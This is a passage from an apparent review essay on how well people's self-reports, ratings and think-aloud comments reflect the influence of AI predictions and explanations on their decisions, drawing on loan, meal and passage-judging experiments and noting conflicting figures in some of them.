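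But Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation between trust and use of the predictions within each group (−0.35 with uncertainty explanations, −0.17 with verdict explanations and −0.35 in the control group). A correlation can be negative in every group and positive overall only if some groups score much higher than others on both measures. These groups were nearly the same, with average trust scores of 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and use of the predictions that differed by at most six percentage points.

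The overall figure and the group figures can't all be right. Sun's thesis repeats the figures without explaining the conflict, and renames trust "subjective reliance". The three group figures average −0.29, which is also the overall correlation between trust and ticking evidence, so they may be mislabelled correlations with evidence, though this is a guess. The positive overall figure is more credible because it agrees with a regression reported beside it.

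Even a correct positive correlation wouldn't show that trust made people use the predictions. They answered the trust questions at the end, so agreeing with the AI several times may have made them trust it more.

### Ranking the parts of a loan screen

In Cau and Spano's loan-approval experiment, 192 of the 288 participants saw explanations, which took the form of similar applicants, feature contributions, a rule or counterfactuals. These 192 participants ranked the loan's attributes, the AI information (its prediction, confidence and past accuracy) and the explanation by how important each had been "in making your final decision".

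People ranked the loan's attributes first, the explanation second and the AI information last. The order was the same for people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't, although Cau and Spano had expected the second group to rank the AI information above the explanation.

A second analysis in the same paper conflicts with this order. When the AI's confidence was high, people ranked the AI information second and the explanation last, but when it was low, the rankings of these two did not differ significantly. Each participant judged four loans of each kind, so the overall ranking should be an average of the two halves. The AI information can't have come last overall if it was clearly ahead of the explanation in one half and roughly level with it in the other. At least one of these results must be wrong, so the only secure finding is that people ranked the loan's attributes first.

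The categories also overlap. For instance, the explanation that used similar applicants showed the AI's prediction for each of them. Someone who noticed that the AI had rejected all three might have said she used the explanation, even though the AI's predictions persuaded her.

The AI's confidence is a good way to test whether people know what influences them. Cau and Spano's participants agreed with the AI much more often when its confidence was high, though they ranked the AI information last overall. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used 62.6% of predictions with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, but they ticked certainty as information they had used in only 31% of decisions. If certainty mattered only in those decisions, people's use of the predictions in them must have differed by about 52 percentage points between high and low certainty.

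That is a large effect, so people may have underreported how much the confidence figure influenced them. But neither experiment varied the confidence shown for the same case. An AI tends to be more confident about clear cases, and people may have agreed with it on those because the file or the evidence was clear. Showing the same loan with different confidence figures to different people would settle whether the figure itself influenced them.

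People may also prefer to say that they studied the case, because saying so makes them sound more conscientious. A loan officer who reads the file and follows the AI could truthfully say she used either one.

### Ratings that failed to predict performance

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning about ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, recommended an answer. For half the meals, it explained the answer with four photographs of similar meals, and for the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Sixty-five people saw both kinds of explanation.

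| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, but they caught more mistakes when the AI showed them similar meals instead (*p* = 0.01). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so choosing the more popular explanation would mainly have made people less able to catch the AI's errors.

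The ratings also depended on the task. Buçinca and colleagues had another 183 people predict what the AI would answer instead of judging the meals themselves. This time, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. People had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, while those judging the meals could skip it and follow the recommendation.

Later studies found similar gaps, such as one between how useful intensive-care doctors rated explanations and how much they looked at them. Ratings still help predict whether people will want to use a system. A bank would want to know if its officers found a list confusing, because they might stop reading it. But officers liking a list doesn't show that it improves their decisions.

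### Thinking aloud

People fill in checklists and ratings after they decide, when they may already have made their reasons more orderly. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) recorded what people said while deciding. Its 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from a biography. They first decided 16 cases alone and in silence. They then decided the same cases while thinking aloud, with the AI's prediction and an explanation in front of them. The AI's predictions were correct in ten of the 16 cases.

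The comments revealed three kinds of intuition that led people to override the AI:

- **The outcome.** One participant believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn good money, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- **The features.** People objected when an explanation gave a feature the wrong weight or missed how two features combined. These objections included the judgements of relevance and mechanism that *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* had proposed in theory.
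- **The AI's limits.** If the explanation showed two similar people and the AI had been wrong about both, participants took this as a sign that it was unreliable here too.

Some people decided without looking at the explanation when they already had a strong opinion and the AI agreed with them. When people were unsure, they tended to study the explanation more closely, and they usually followed the AI if they found nothing wrong with it. In those cases, the explanation could contribute to a decision without giving people a reason they actively believed.

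Thinking aloud can also show whether people who rely on a prediction accept its explanation. In the biography task, when the words that most influenced the AI's prediction were highlighted, people switched from their own correct answer to the AI's wrong one in ten cases. In three of these, they said their own intuition was weak, and in another three, they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but still followed the prediction.

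A before-and-after comparison would count all ten cases as identical switches, and an eye tracker might show that people had read the highlighted words every time. Only their comments show that in four cases they followed the AI's prediction even though they had rejected its explanation. The highlighting may still have affected those four decisions. One participant complained that it made them "think less", and thinking less could weaken a person's judgement whether or not they accept the AI's reasons.

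Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't isolate or quantify the effect of each kind of intuition. They had no group that saw predictions without explanations. In both tasks, people were right about 71% of the time when they saw similar examples, compared with 61% and 64% when they saw feature-based explanations. But the examples included the true income or profession of the people in them, which gave participants additional evidence about the task and may account for some of the advantage.

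Thinking aloud may change how people decide. Buçinca and colleagues repeated their meal task with 11 people who thought aloud, and eight of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals, the opposite of the online result, where 37% did. The researchers suspect that talking made people analyse the explanations more carefully. If the true rate were 37%, eight or more out of 11 people would prefer that AI only about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But these participants were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, which could also explain the difference. To find out, researchers would need to assign people at random to talk or stay silent.

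What people say can also conflict with what they do in the same session. Many of the 11 said that similar meals made the AI's errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with its errors more often when they saw similar meals.

### Checking reports against behaviour

Self-reports are most valuable for influences that leave no other trace. Warren and colleagues hid the names of the passages' sources, and some participants tried to judge each passage's reliability from its format and language. They often found passages with statistics more credible. Others wrote that they became suspicious when an explanation didn't match the evidence. Click records would show only that these people had opened the passages.

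Such reasons matter to designers, and decisions and clicks may not reveal them. Two loan officers could make the same decisions and clicks while ignoring the list for different reasons. One may ignore it because it put the applicant's postcode first, which is a possible fault in the model. Another may ignore it because she has forty files to finish and needs more time.

How often people say they used an explanation is a much less useful measure of its influence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people with real explanations said they had used them in about 60% of decisions, but their decisions did not differ significantly from those of people who had only a restated verdict. The first group may have been describing what they read or found reassuring.

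A bank could test how well its officers' reports of what they used reflect what influenced them. It could have them complete a checklist for 20 files and separate those who usually tick the feature list from those who rarely do. For the next 20 files, it would randomly vary the content of the feature list while keeping the prediction the same. The bank would group the officers using only the earlier files, because the content of a feature list can affect whether they tick it. If those who usually report using the feature list respond more strongly to changes in it, their answers are at least a rough guide to its influence. If both groups respond equally, the bank would do better to rely on the experiment.
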